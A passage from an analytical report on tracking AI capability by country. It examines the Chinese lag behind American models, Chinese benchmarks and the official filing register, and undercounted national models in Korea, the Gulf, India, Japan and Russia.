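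There is also some evidence that Western testers understate Chinese models. A model's scores can depend heavily on how the tester sets it up. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, its scores fell by 5% to 10%, which would have taken it from well above Claude Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME to about level with it. METR spent roughly one working day per model trying to get the best performance from the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and an unreliable connection limited its tests of Qwen2.5-72B.

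Private tests can underrate open models. Testers who want to protect their questions often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work slightly worse than the developer's own. Some private benchmarks have also leaked to developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores and made the gap look too large.

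Most of these objections don't apply to CAISI's results. CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. It isn't neutral, since part of its job is to advance American leadership in AI. But it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the model did badly.

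Language is harder to rule out. On MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, CAISI (2025) gave Kimi K2 Thinking 83.2%, against 87.7% for GPT-5 and 83.8% for Claude Opus 4, so translating the questions revealed no hidden Chinese lead. But MMMLU is a translated American test, and a Chinese model could still be better at work that involves Chinese law, schools or software.

Training toward public tests appears to distort the measured size of the gap more than its change over time. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests. A chart built on public tests would have correctly shown Chinese and other open models falling behind, but it would have made them look about four months closer than they were. The measured change would also be wrong if one side began training harder toward the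 tests than before.

### Open-weight models and closed Chinese models

Many estimates of the Chinese lag are based on open-weight models, because outsiders can test those most easily. But OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral have also released open-weight models. Repeating the 17-benchmark analysis with only Chinese open models gave almost the same lag as using all open models from July 2024 onward. Before that, the Chinese lag was notably larger, because Meta's Llama models had been the best open ones. Using all open-weight models to estimate China's lag therefore places China too close to the frontier in the early years and about right later, which makes Chinese progress look slower than it was.

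In late 2025, Epoch AI put Chinese models seven months behind on average and open-weight models only three. The figures differ partly because the three-month one covered open models from any country, while the average for China went back to 2023.

Counting only open-weight models also leaves out closed Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, more than two and a half times as much as Kimi K2.5. That estimate has the lowest confidence grade and could be off by a factor of 30, but it suggests that a compute chart limited to open models could miss the largest Chinese training runs. Capability charts show less sign of this so far. In spring 2026, Epoch AI scored the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1 and the open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6.

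That could change without testers noticing, because closed Chinese models are harder to test. Testers can run an open model on their own machines, as CAISI does, but to test a closed one they must send their questions to the company's servers. A tester with private questions may reasonably refuse to do that. The model would then have scores only on public benchmarks, which make Chinese models look stronger than they are, or no scores at all.

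Companies sometimes offer a model as a service before they publish its weights, so even an open model can be hard to test at first. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in between and ran only some of their hacking tests because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability uses one benchmark, while estimates for other models use several. NDTV reported that Alibaba likewise announced Qwen3.8 Max with a plan to release the weights later.

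### The gap between internal models

Public models can't settle how far apart the two countries are internally. If each side releases its models after some delay, then:

internal lag = public lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay

If the public lag is five months, American companies wait two months to release a model, and Chinese companies wait two weeks, the internal lag is six and a half months. If Chinese companies wait four months instead, the internal lag is only three months.

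The delay in American releases is at least partly known. In July 2026, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models. Later evidence supports at least part of this. Anthropic had Model 2 the day before Kimi K3 came out, and by early August OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra and was delaying its release.

There is much less evidence about Chinese companies. Those that are behind have good reason to release models quickly, because a strong new model wins them attention and customers, so their release delays may well be short. But spending figures from MiniMax and Z.ai show that most of their research computing went to something other than the final training of published models. Much of it could have gone to internal models, though these aren't necessarily better than the published ones.

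The formula also shows how China could appear to catch up without improving any faster. If American companies' release delays grow by two months over a year and nothing else changes, the public lag shrinks by two months and the internal lag stays the same. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect Chinese models to overtake American ones, but the predicted date would depend mostly on when American companies release their models.

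## Which Chinese-language sources can fill the gap, and how reliable are they?

Chinese-language sources are better for finding models that trackers miss than for measuring them. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with China's internet regulator, but its register doesn't cover their abilities or training compute. Chinese benchmarks score some closed models within weeks of launch. But the tests can be small, and the best-known ranking changes so much between rounds that a tracker can't simply add its scores to a trend line.

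### Benchmarks and leaderboards

SuperCLUE, which grew out of the Chinese-language test set CLUE, held general rounds in March, July and November 2026. 快科技's *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, gives the July weights as 25% for coding as an agent, 18% for mathematics, 16% each for science, following exact instructions and avoiding made-up facts, and 9% for planning. All 12 models in that round were Chinese, so the results couldn't show how far they were behind American models.

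The March round had 22 models, some of them foreign. According to 天天值得买's self-published article *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was the highest-scoring Chinese model, 0.95 points behind GPT-5.4 in third place.

Three Chinese models tied for first in SuperCLUE's November ranking, which treats scores within one point of each other as a tie. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% on agentic coding, 15.38 points more than their predecessors. The older models had run out of time on 69.23% and 26.92% of the tasks.

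The article doesn't give the number of tasks, but all four percentages are whole multiples of 1/26, so there were probably 26. With so few tasks, chance would typically move a coding score by about ten points. If coding still counts for a quarter of the total, that alone would move the total by more than two points. A one-point margin for ties is therefore too narrow.

Scores from different rounds aren't comparable either. The best score fell from 71.48 in July to 61.61 in November, even though Qwen4-Max beat its predecessor by 18.39 points on the November test. A chart of top scores would therefore make Chinese models appear to have declined when they hadn't. A tracker could still build a trend by linking the rounds through models tested in both, as the ECI does with benchmarks.

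Neither 快科技 article mentions who paid for the tests. The November article lists gains for Qwen4-Max and Hy4 at length but gives no sub-score for Kimi, so it reads partly like publicity for Alibaba and Tencent.

OpenCompass is more open about its methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute that runs it, also develops its own models, so it isn't a disinterested judge. *OpenCompass* (OpenCompass Team, 2026) described new work on the platform as recently as June. OpenCompass' *数据集统计* lists the datasets its software supports, with links to the originals. They include LawBench, a test of Chinese law, which could help measure abilities that translated American tests miss, although models may have trained on its public questions.

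The January 2026 ranking from OpenCompass (司南) covered 26 Chinese and foreign models. 司南's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* (2026) put Google's Gemini 3 Pro first. Models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba were in the top ten, with iFlytek's Spark X1.5 and Tencent's HY 2.0 Think close behind. Trackers could use the ranking to find models like Spark, which gets little attention abroad.

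The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed institute, runs FlagEval. *FlagEval-Arena*, by Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, describes its equivalent of Arena, which is aimed at Chinese users, includes more models from Chinese institutions, and also covers images and video. C-Eval, a 2023 set of almost 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, is now mainly useful for older models, since strong ones had passed 90% by 2024.

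Universities have less commercial interest in the results, but they can be slow to update their rankings. LLMEval, an academic project, ranks 59 models using a bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions in 13 disciplines, which is hard to memorize because of its size. The ranking still includes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well over a year old. ByteDance's closed Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro comes first, with about 94 points out of 100, and the model in 20th place has about 84.

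Another Doubao model came first in a 2025 test of reasoning in Chinese at the University of Hong Kong, with GPT-5 second. But 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues ran Doubao in its thinking mode and GPT-5 in automatic mode, in which the system decides how long to reason (*大语言模型推理能力榜*). That could account for some of Doubao's lead. In 2026, they tested 28 vision models on new questions, written to prevent cheating (*多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告*). Foreign models were clearly ahead in logical reasoning, while Chinese ones did well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings.

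The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also tests models. Companies often apply for its assessments and then advertise the grade they received. An advertised grade can confirm that a product exists, but companies that fail have no reason to announce it, so a tracker that collected these grades would get a sample skewed toward good results.

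Specialized rankings may be the best place to find little-known developers. In November, ITBear's *国产文生图模型首度登顶全球第一！ArtArk 斩获 SuperCLUE 榜首* (2026) reported that the image generator ArtArk had become the first Chinese model to top SuperCLUE's text-to-image ranking. Such a result could prompt Epoch AI's staff to look for documentation, even if they didn't trust the score.

### SuperCLUE and Arena in November 2026

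Arena's overall top ten for the week of November 16 to 22 was entirely American, with six models from Anthropic, three from Google and one from Meta. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Kimi K3 as the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 22nd place. Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 were 26th, 29th and 30th.

Of the three models that tied for first among Chinese models on SuperCLUE that week, only Kimi K3.1 Pro was on this list. All three appeared on Arena's separate boards for web design and for agents:

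| Model | SuperCLUE score | Arena, overall | Arena, front-end development | Arena, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 61.61 | Not listed | 9th (1751) | 18th |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.46 | 29th (1482) | 17th (1683) | 24th |
| Hy4 | 61.01 | Not listed | 26th (1650) | 21st |

The simplest explanation for the two missing models is that they are new. Alibaba and Tencent launched them in November, and Arena doesn't rank a model until it has enough votes. SuperCLUE only has to run its questions, so it can be the better source for a few weeks after a launch.

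The difference in order is harder to explain. Qwen4-Max leads Hy4 by 101 points on Arena's front-end board, which on the Elo scale means voters would prefer its work about 64% of the time. SuperCLUE gave the two models identical scores for agentic coding. Arena's voters judge web pages, partly by how they look, while SuperCLUE tests whether an agent can complete a programming job, so two models could easily tie on one and not the other. SuperCLUE's test also has 26 tasks, which could be too few to show a real difference.

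The Arena and SuperCLUE rankings agreed more closely in the summer. IT之家 listed Qwen3.8-Max fifth and Kimi K3 13th on Arena for the week of July 27, and the two models ranked first and second on SuperCLUE's July list. SuperCLUE's third-ranked model, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, was not among the Chinese models listed in Arena's top 25.

ByteDance had done better on Arena in February. Cherry AI's *模型榜单* (2026), which copies Arena's data, ranks "dola-seed-2.0-preview" fifth. Chinese rankings call the same model family Doubao, so a tracker that matches models by name could count one model twice or miss its existing score.

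SuperCLUE's July and November results can't show whether Chinese tests favor Chinese models overall, because they compare Chinese models with one another. OpenCompass's January ranking gives some indication, since at least four of its top ten were Chinese, compared with one of the top nine on Arena in late February. The two lists agree on the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, if newer models are excluded. It was fourth on Arena, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and two settings of Claude Opus 4.6, all of which were newer. The lists are four weeks apart, which is long enough for new American models to push several Chinese ones out of a top ten, so the comparison exaggerates any difference in how the tests treat the two countries' models.

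American tests, by contrast, may understate what Chinese models can do. 钛媒体's *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”*, an October 2026 article from a Chinese technology outlet, examines why Chinese models did badly on workplace tests from Surge AI, an American data company. In Surge's coding test, Claude and GPT ran inside tools built by their own developers, while GLM, Kimi and Tencent's model ran in a third-party tool. Qwen 3.8 Max, which ran in Alibaba's own tool, scored highest among the Chinese models with 20.6%, against 14.4% for GLM 5.3. The tool may explain Qwen's lead, or Qwen may be the better model. Surge would have to run both models in the same tool to find out.

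The article also notes that Surge tested older versions of Kimi and DeepSeek, and that its medical tasks involve insurance and compliance rules, which differ between countries. A Chinese tester could use Chinese workplace tasks and each developer's preferred tools. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 41.7% of the same coding tasks, and the choice of tool would have to matter a great deal to explain a gap that large.

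Testers on both sides have a financial reason to favor certain conclusions. Surge sells expert evaluation and training data to AI laboratories, so it profits if companies decide that cheap public tests are worthless. 钛媒体 advises readers to check who wrote the questions, how many there were and who paid.

### The official register

China requires companies to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. An app that only calls a model whose provider has already filed goes through a simpler local registration. Both kinds of service must show users the model's name and number.

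The CAC publishes totals for generative AI service filings every two months. Its latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), came out on November 20. Earlier totals are in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

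| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 第一财经 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Ten of the filings between July and October were for AI that runs on phones. The increase is weak evidence that Chinese AI development sped up, because the total also depends on what companies have to file and how strictly the CAC enforces the rules. 植德律师事务所's July digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against violations, over ten times the number of filed services. Some of those products probably broke rules unrelated to filing, but the figure suggests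 that the register misses part of even the public market.

A service is also different from a model, since several companies can build services on one open-weight model, and a single service can replace its model several times. The notice for September and October records only one change to an existing filing, although Moonshot updated Kimi and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in those months. Upgrades like these must either appear as new filings or not appear at all. In November, 第一财经 carried news that Apple had extended its Chinese AI filing to tablets and laptops, a change that needn't involve a new model.

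The register is still useful for finding companies and dates. Provincial offices publish their own lists, often before the CAC does. 北京日报's *北京市新增22款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) announced 22 new services in Beijing on September 24, bringing the city's total to 319. The national notice covering September came eight weeks later. Trackers can therefore find new developers sooner by following the provincial lists.

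Filing dates might also help estimate Chinese release delays, about which little is known. But a filing date, like a date of outside testing, shows only that some version of the system existed by then. The company could have switched to a newer model before launch.

The register can't reveal a company's most advanced internal systems. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes the data as covering public-facing models. Systems that companies use only for their own research, sell only to other businesses or supply to the armed forces can stay outside it. If a public service is missing, the company may never have built it or may still be waiting for approval. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers to ask whether the filing process works as simple registration or as licensing. The more freely officials can refuse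 a filing, the more finished systems the register will leave out.

### Technical reports, share sales and tenders

Company technical reports are the best Chinese source on training compute. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, stated that the model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so:

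6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Outsiders can count the parameters in published weights, but they can't verify the number of training tokens. Companies rarely publish this much detail about closed models, so technical reports mostly improve the records of models that trackers already know about. The reports are less reliable on ability, because the company chooses which benchmarks to include.

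Stock-exchange filings cover whole companies, including work on models they never release. Directors can face legal penalties for false statements, which makes the figures more trustworthy than those in a launch announcement. The best example so far is the research spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before going public. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly US$4 billion) by selling more new shares in Hong Kong in July 2026, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. That gives a rough idea of what the company can afford, but doesn't show how much it will spend on computing or whether the resulting models will be good. Developers that haven't gone public disclose much less.

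Procurement notices can reveal systems that were never publicly released. Chinese government bodies and state-owned companies publish many of their tenders, often with the winning supplier and the price. A notice can show that a hospital or ministry agreed to buy an AI system, but it seldom shows how well the system works. Secret purchases are missing, and a tender may describe a system the buyer wants rather than one a supplier has built.

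### Translators and interpreters

Most English readers get this material through a few organizations. The newsletter ChinaTalk explains Chinese technology policy. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, reports on AI safety work in China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates official documents and has used military procurement notices to study what the Chinese armed forces buy. These groups know the institutions and the vocabulary, and machine translation can't fully replace that knowledge. However, they choose what to cover, and they are better suited to covering policy documents than to publishing monthly updates on 30 minor models.

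One widely available dataset shows how a mistake can spread. In 2025, the research firm Trivium China put thousands of registration records into a spreadsheet for *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* used that spreadsheet to report that China's register held 3,739 generative AI tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025 and was growing by 250 to 300 tools a month.

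Those figures can't describe the filings in the table above, which numbered 302 four months earlier and grew by only 446 in all of 2025. The spreadsheet most likely draws on a separate, broader register of algorithms that generate or alter content. Someone who compared Gradient Flow's April 2025 figure with the CAC's October 2026 figure would conclude that two thirds of China's generative AI services had disappeared.

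Translation causes a similar problem with the official totals. The CAC uses 备案 for the national filing of services and 登记 for the local registration of apps, but English sources often use "registered" for both. Digital Policy Alert describes the 302 services as registered, and the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) uses the same word for the city's models. "Registered AI in China" could therefore mean 1,245 services, 955 apps or all 2,200. Checking the original notice takes a few minutes, since it is two paragraphs long and gives the numbers in ordinary digits.

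## How well are developers in the Gulf, Korea, Japan, India and Russia covered?

Trackers cover these developers poorly, even though many of them publish models that anyone can download. In spring 2026, South Korea's count of notable models for 2025 rose from five to eight after its government asked Stanford to check. India is missing from an August 2026 list of countries with large models, although an Indian company had released two by April. The missing models with a known score or size are all far from the world frontier, so these gaps barely affect forecasts of the best AI. They matter much more when counting each country's models or the number of countries that can build a capable one.

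### Notable models by country

Stanford soon revised the totals of 50 American and 30 Chinese models in its AI Index. It published the index on April 13, and ten days later South Korea's science ministry announced that the Korean figure would change, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Stanford HAI's revised chapter uses a newer copy of Epoch AI's database.

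| Location of developers | Notable models of 2025, database copy of February 12 | Database copy of April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each | 1 each |
| Singapore | Not shown | 1 |
| Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Japan, India, Russia | Not shown | Not shown |

A place marked "not shown" may still have had notable models, because the chart covers only selected places. The counts in the first version add up to 89, but the index had 95 notable models for the year, so at least six models either came from a country the chart left out or had no country assigned. In the revised version, the counts add up to 107 for 102 models, because a model with authors in two countries counts for both.

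Between the two versions, the index gained seven models, but the countries' totals on the chart rose by a combined 18. New models alone would explain that only if each came from more than two countries on average, so some of the increase probably came from crediting countries with models already in the index. A country's total can evidently change a good deal just because existing models are credited differently.

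South Korea's total grew the most in percentage terms. DigitalToday (2026) lists four models from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Stanford HAI's first version already credited LG with four models, so it included only one from the other four companies. Those companies were known in Korea, since all of them were taking part in a government project to develop Korean models.

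Korea had no notable models in the 2024 edition of the index and one in the 2025 edition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*. Much of the sudden rise from zero to one to eight is real, because the government project only began in 2025. But the last three models are in the index partly because a ministry checked the report, and countries whose governments didn't check may have had models left out in the same way.

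A wider count by Stanford HAI includes every publicly documented model Epoch had found by the end of 2025. The United States had 1,618 and China 849. The rest of East Asia and the Pacific had 330, the Middle East and North Africa 74, and South Asia 21. Stanford calls the figures for the less covered regions conservative because documentation there is less systematic. Sub-Saharan Africa doesn't appear in the count, although African researchers have published several language models.

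### How the rules favor publication in English

Most of Epoch's rules for the "notable" label favor English in practice, although none of them mention language. A model needs a widely read paper to collect 5,000 citations, and researchers mostly read and cite papers in English. If a company announces its model only in a Korean or Russian press release, researchers have no paper to cite.

Epoch AI counts a record score only on a "recognised" benchmark, which means one with 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions, has a peer-reviewed paper, and so do MERA for Russian and MILU for 11 Indian languages. A record on any of them could qualify a model, but the model would have to beat the American and Chinese models in that language, and Epoch's staff would have to notice the result.

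The threshold of one million monthly users is harder to reach in a small market. A company that serves only South Korea needs about one person in 50 to use its model, while an American company can draw users from anywhere in the world.

The cost rule gets stricter over time because the minimum rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If the most expensive training run grows from $100 million to $1 billion, the minimum rises from $1 million to $10 million. A national project with a steady budget of $5 million would qualify at first but not later, so a count of notable models could fall even if the project kept producing better ones.

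Epoch's search also puts more effort into Chinese than into other foreign languages. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which republishes Epoch's data on models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, says the search of non-English media and leaderboards focused on Chinese sources. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP that it might have missed, Epoch checked two leaderboards focused on China. Nobody seems to have made a comparable effort for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean or Russian.

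### Missing models in each region

Epoch AI has a web page for each of about 300 models. In June 2026, these included old models such as GPT-2 and T5, but only four from the Gulf, Korea, Japan, India and Russia combined, all early versions of the Emirates' Falcon.

Epoch's database can include a model that has no page of its own, as LG's four notable models show. A missing page therefore doesn't prove that Epoch has overlooked a model, but a reader browsing the pages won't find it.

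| Region | Main developers | Model omitted or recorded late | Where the gap is | Local source a tracker could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver | Three models from 2025 | First version of the AI Index | KMMLU; science ministry's project |
| Gulf | TII, MBZUAI, HUMAIN | Falcon-H1 | Epoch's model pages | Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard |
| India | Sarvam AI, BharatGen | Sarvam 105B | List of countries with large models; Epoch's model pages | MILU; AIKosh |
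| Japan | Preferred Networks, NTT, Sakana AI | PLaMo | Epoch's model pages | Nejumi leaderboard; GENIAC projects |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | GigaChat 3 Ultra | Epoch's model pages | MERA |

LG is the exception among these developers. It publishes its models' weights, and *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that Epoch had labeled several of them notable by July 2025. One of these, EXAONE Path, analyzes pathology images, so LG's count of notable models also mixes specialized systems with general language models.

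In the Gulf, the newest Falcon model with a page on Epoch is Falcon 2 11B, which the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released in May 2024. Epoch has no page for its successor, Falcon-H1. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the research firm Counterpoint credits Falcon-H1 for the Emirates' position in its index of national AI efforts. Epoch also has no page for the K2 models from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, or for any model from HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company.

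Smaller Gulf states are building models too. Counterpoint expected Qatar to launch Fanar 3.0 in 2026 and Oman to expand its Mu'een model, while Kuwait and Bahrain were still planning. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard could help trackers find and compare such models, although TII helped set it up and competes on it.

India offers the clearest omission. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, trained two models from scratch with computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI program. The larger one, Sarvam 105B, has 106 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). daily.dev, a news site for programmers, gives its training data as 12 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives:

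6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is seven times the threshold for Our World in Data's list. Sarvam 30B, with 2.4 billion active parameters and 16 trillion training tokens, comes to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP and should also qualify. Both models were out by April 2, but India isn't among the countries in the version updated on August 19. That file gives April 10 as the publication date of Epoch's data, so the copy may be older than the August date implies. India's absence may just be due to Epoch's usual lag in adding less prominent models.

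The omission can't be due to secrecy, because Sarvam AI offers both models for download on Hugging Face and on AIKosh, the Indian government's collection of models and datasets. A tracker that checked AIKosh regularly would also be more likely to find models from BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by Indian universities.

Independent scores are still necessary, because local publicity can overstate a model's abilities. According to daily.dev, Sarvam 105B is competitive with DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini and sets records on Indian-language benchmarks. Artificial Analysis gave it 18 points on its general index, below four open models of similar size, which scored between 22 and 33. On a hard test of terminal work, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5%, against 20.5% for China's GLM-4.5-Air. Both accounts could be partly right, because the model did relatively well on some other agent tests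 and the general index doesn't measure Indian languages.

Japan's industry ministry runs GENIAC, a program that subsidizes the computing power developers use for training. A tracker could use the list of chosen projects to identify developers to follow. Epoch has no page for the telephone company NTT, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI or Preferred Networks, which makes the PLaMo models. The Nejumi leaderboard tests both Japanese and foreign models in Japanese, so it is more useful for comparisons than a list of Japanese products.

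Our World in Data's list includes Russia, so Epoch must know of at least one large Russian model. But Epoch has no page for any model from the state-owned bank Sber or the internet company Yandex. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* describes Sber's model as original, trained on 14 trillion tokens and among the most capable open models in the world. That description reads like advertising. MERA, the obvious Russian test of the model's capability, comes from an industry alliance that includes both Sber and Yandex, though an outside tester could download GigaChat and run MERA independently.

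### Whose model is it?

Even with complete records, tracker maintainers have to decide which country to credit for a model, because many national models are built on foreign ones. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national projects, finds both models built from scratch and versions of foreign models such as Meta's Llama. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an inventory by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that most countries with model projects adapt foreign open-weight models to local data. Llama is the base in 14 of the 25 projects that name one, followed by models from Mistral, Google and Alibaba.

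Sarvam has both trained its own models and adapted existing ones. Its earlier Sarvam M, adapted from the French company Mistral's Mistral Small, scored eight points on Artificial Analysis' index. MBZUAI's K2 Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Sakana AI is known for merging existing models into new ones, which makes it hard to assign the new models a single country of origin.

Whether to count these models depends on the purpose. A count of countries that can train a large model should exclude them, because most of the ability and computing power came from abroad, but a count of places where people can run and modify a capable model without foreign permission should include them. CNAS says most governments define AI sovereignty roughly in this second sense. Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* has separate columns for a model's base and for the computing used to adapt it, so users can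 pick out adapted models wherever Epoch has filled in those columns.

Foreign-owned laboratories cause the opposite problem, because the work happens in one country and the owner is in another. Google DeepMind is based in London, and in early 2025 Epoch's table tagged Gemini 1.0 Ultra as American, British and "Multinational". The latest AI Index lists 14 Google models for 2025 but only one British model, although its rule is to assign a model to every country where an author's institution is based. If Google's 2025 models had the same tags as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Britain's count should be far higher. Either Epoch has changed its tags or the index's counts don't follow its stated rule.

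A change in tags might also explain some oddities in the list of countries with large models. Our World in Data listed 22 countries and territories in September 2025 and 20 in August 2026. Belgium, Brazil, India, Ireland and the Netherlands dropped off, while Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined. The counts are cumulative, so a country can only drop off if somebody revises the records. Our World in Data notes that one model can count for several countries through its authors' employers. India's earlier entry could have been a joint project of this kind, since Sarvam had not yet released its two large models.

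Shares of computing power are even more sensitive to such choices. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* divides the training compute of each multi-country model equally among the countries. Epoch roughly estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an American-owned model, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Splitting that equally between the United States and Britain would give Britain 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimate for Mistral Large 2, the largest French model near the top of Epoch's table. That half share alone would make Britain appear to be ahead of France.

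The same question could soon arise in the Gulf. MBZUAI has research offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, so some of the work behind an Emirati model may take place in California. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI's Stargate data-center project has partnerships in the Emirates, South Korea and India. If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, a tracker that classifies models by their authors' employers will still list it as American, while a tracker of data centers will count the computing power under the Emirates.

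### Effect on forecasts

Leaving out a model changes the world trend only if that model was the best in the world when it came out, and the evidence points strongly against that. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the top score on Artificial Analysis' index on June 7 as 61.4, for Claude Opus 4.8. Sarvam 105B scored 18 in April, which is more than 40 points lower, assuming the index didn't change much in those two months.

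Upstage came closer. On May 30, its chief executive announced that an unfinished version of its next Solar model had passed 40 points, according to aiscroll's *South Korea Breaks Into US-China AI Top Tier*. This is the company's claim, and the finished model may score higher. But it would need to gain more than 20 points to set a record, and 13 models from American and Chinese companies were already above 51.

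GigaChat 3 Ultra has no comparable score, but the amount of its training data limits how much computing Sber can have used. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 in early 2025. To use that much on GigaChat's 14 trillion training tokens, a model would need about 5.5 trillion active parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about half that many in total (2.8 trillion, according to CNAS 2026). GigaChat activates only some of its parameters for each token, so it must have used far less computing than Grok 3. Sarvam 105B used less than a 600th as much as Grok 3. About two thirds of the national models that CNAS examined have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so most other national models are probably small too.

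A secret model would be harder to rule out. Epoch estimates that about 18% of the world's AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China, although American companies presumably use much of it. But governments usually pay for national models partly for prestige, and South Korea's government went to some trouble to have its models counted. A government that owned the best model in the world would have to want to keep that particular model hidden.

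The known omissions have much larger effects on other measures:

| Measure | Without the missing models | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on Artificial Analysis' index, June 2026 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| South Korea's notable models of 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Countries with a model above 40 points on that index | 2 | 3, if Upstage is right |
| Countries and territories with a model above 10²³ FLOP | 20 | 21 |

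The number of countries counted as capable depends heavily on the threshold. If the best Korean model had previously scored 39, a gain of two points would have raised the number of countries above 40 from two to three, but hardly changed the gap between Korea and the leaders. A forecaster interested in how widely AI ability is spreading would learn more from each country's best score than from this count.

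Training a model at the 10²³ FLOP threshold costs as little as a few hundred thousand dollars, which many governments and companies could afford. In Epoch's early-2025 table, every model above 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP came from the United States, China or France, or from Britain if Gemini counts as partly British. None came from the Gulf, Korea, Japan, India or Russia. Adding a dozen overlooked models of Sarvam's size would add countries to the list above 10²³ FLOP but not to the list above 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

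It is also uncertain whether the ability to train large models is still spreading to more countries. Our World in Data's list shrank by two countries between September 2025 and August 2026, but CNAS counted 21 national projects training models from scratch below the frontier in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. The two sources measure different things, since one country can have several projects and a project may be too small for the list. CNAS's count is the better guide to whether more countries are trying, because CNAS looked specifically for national projects, while Our World in Data's list can lose a country through a change in how the data is recorded. The count is less useful for judging how many have succeeded, because it can include a project before its model is any good.

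## Why is progress in robotics hard to track?

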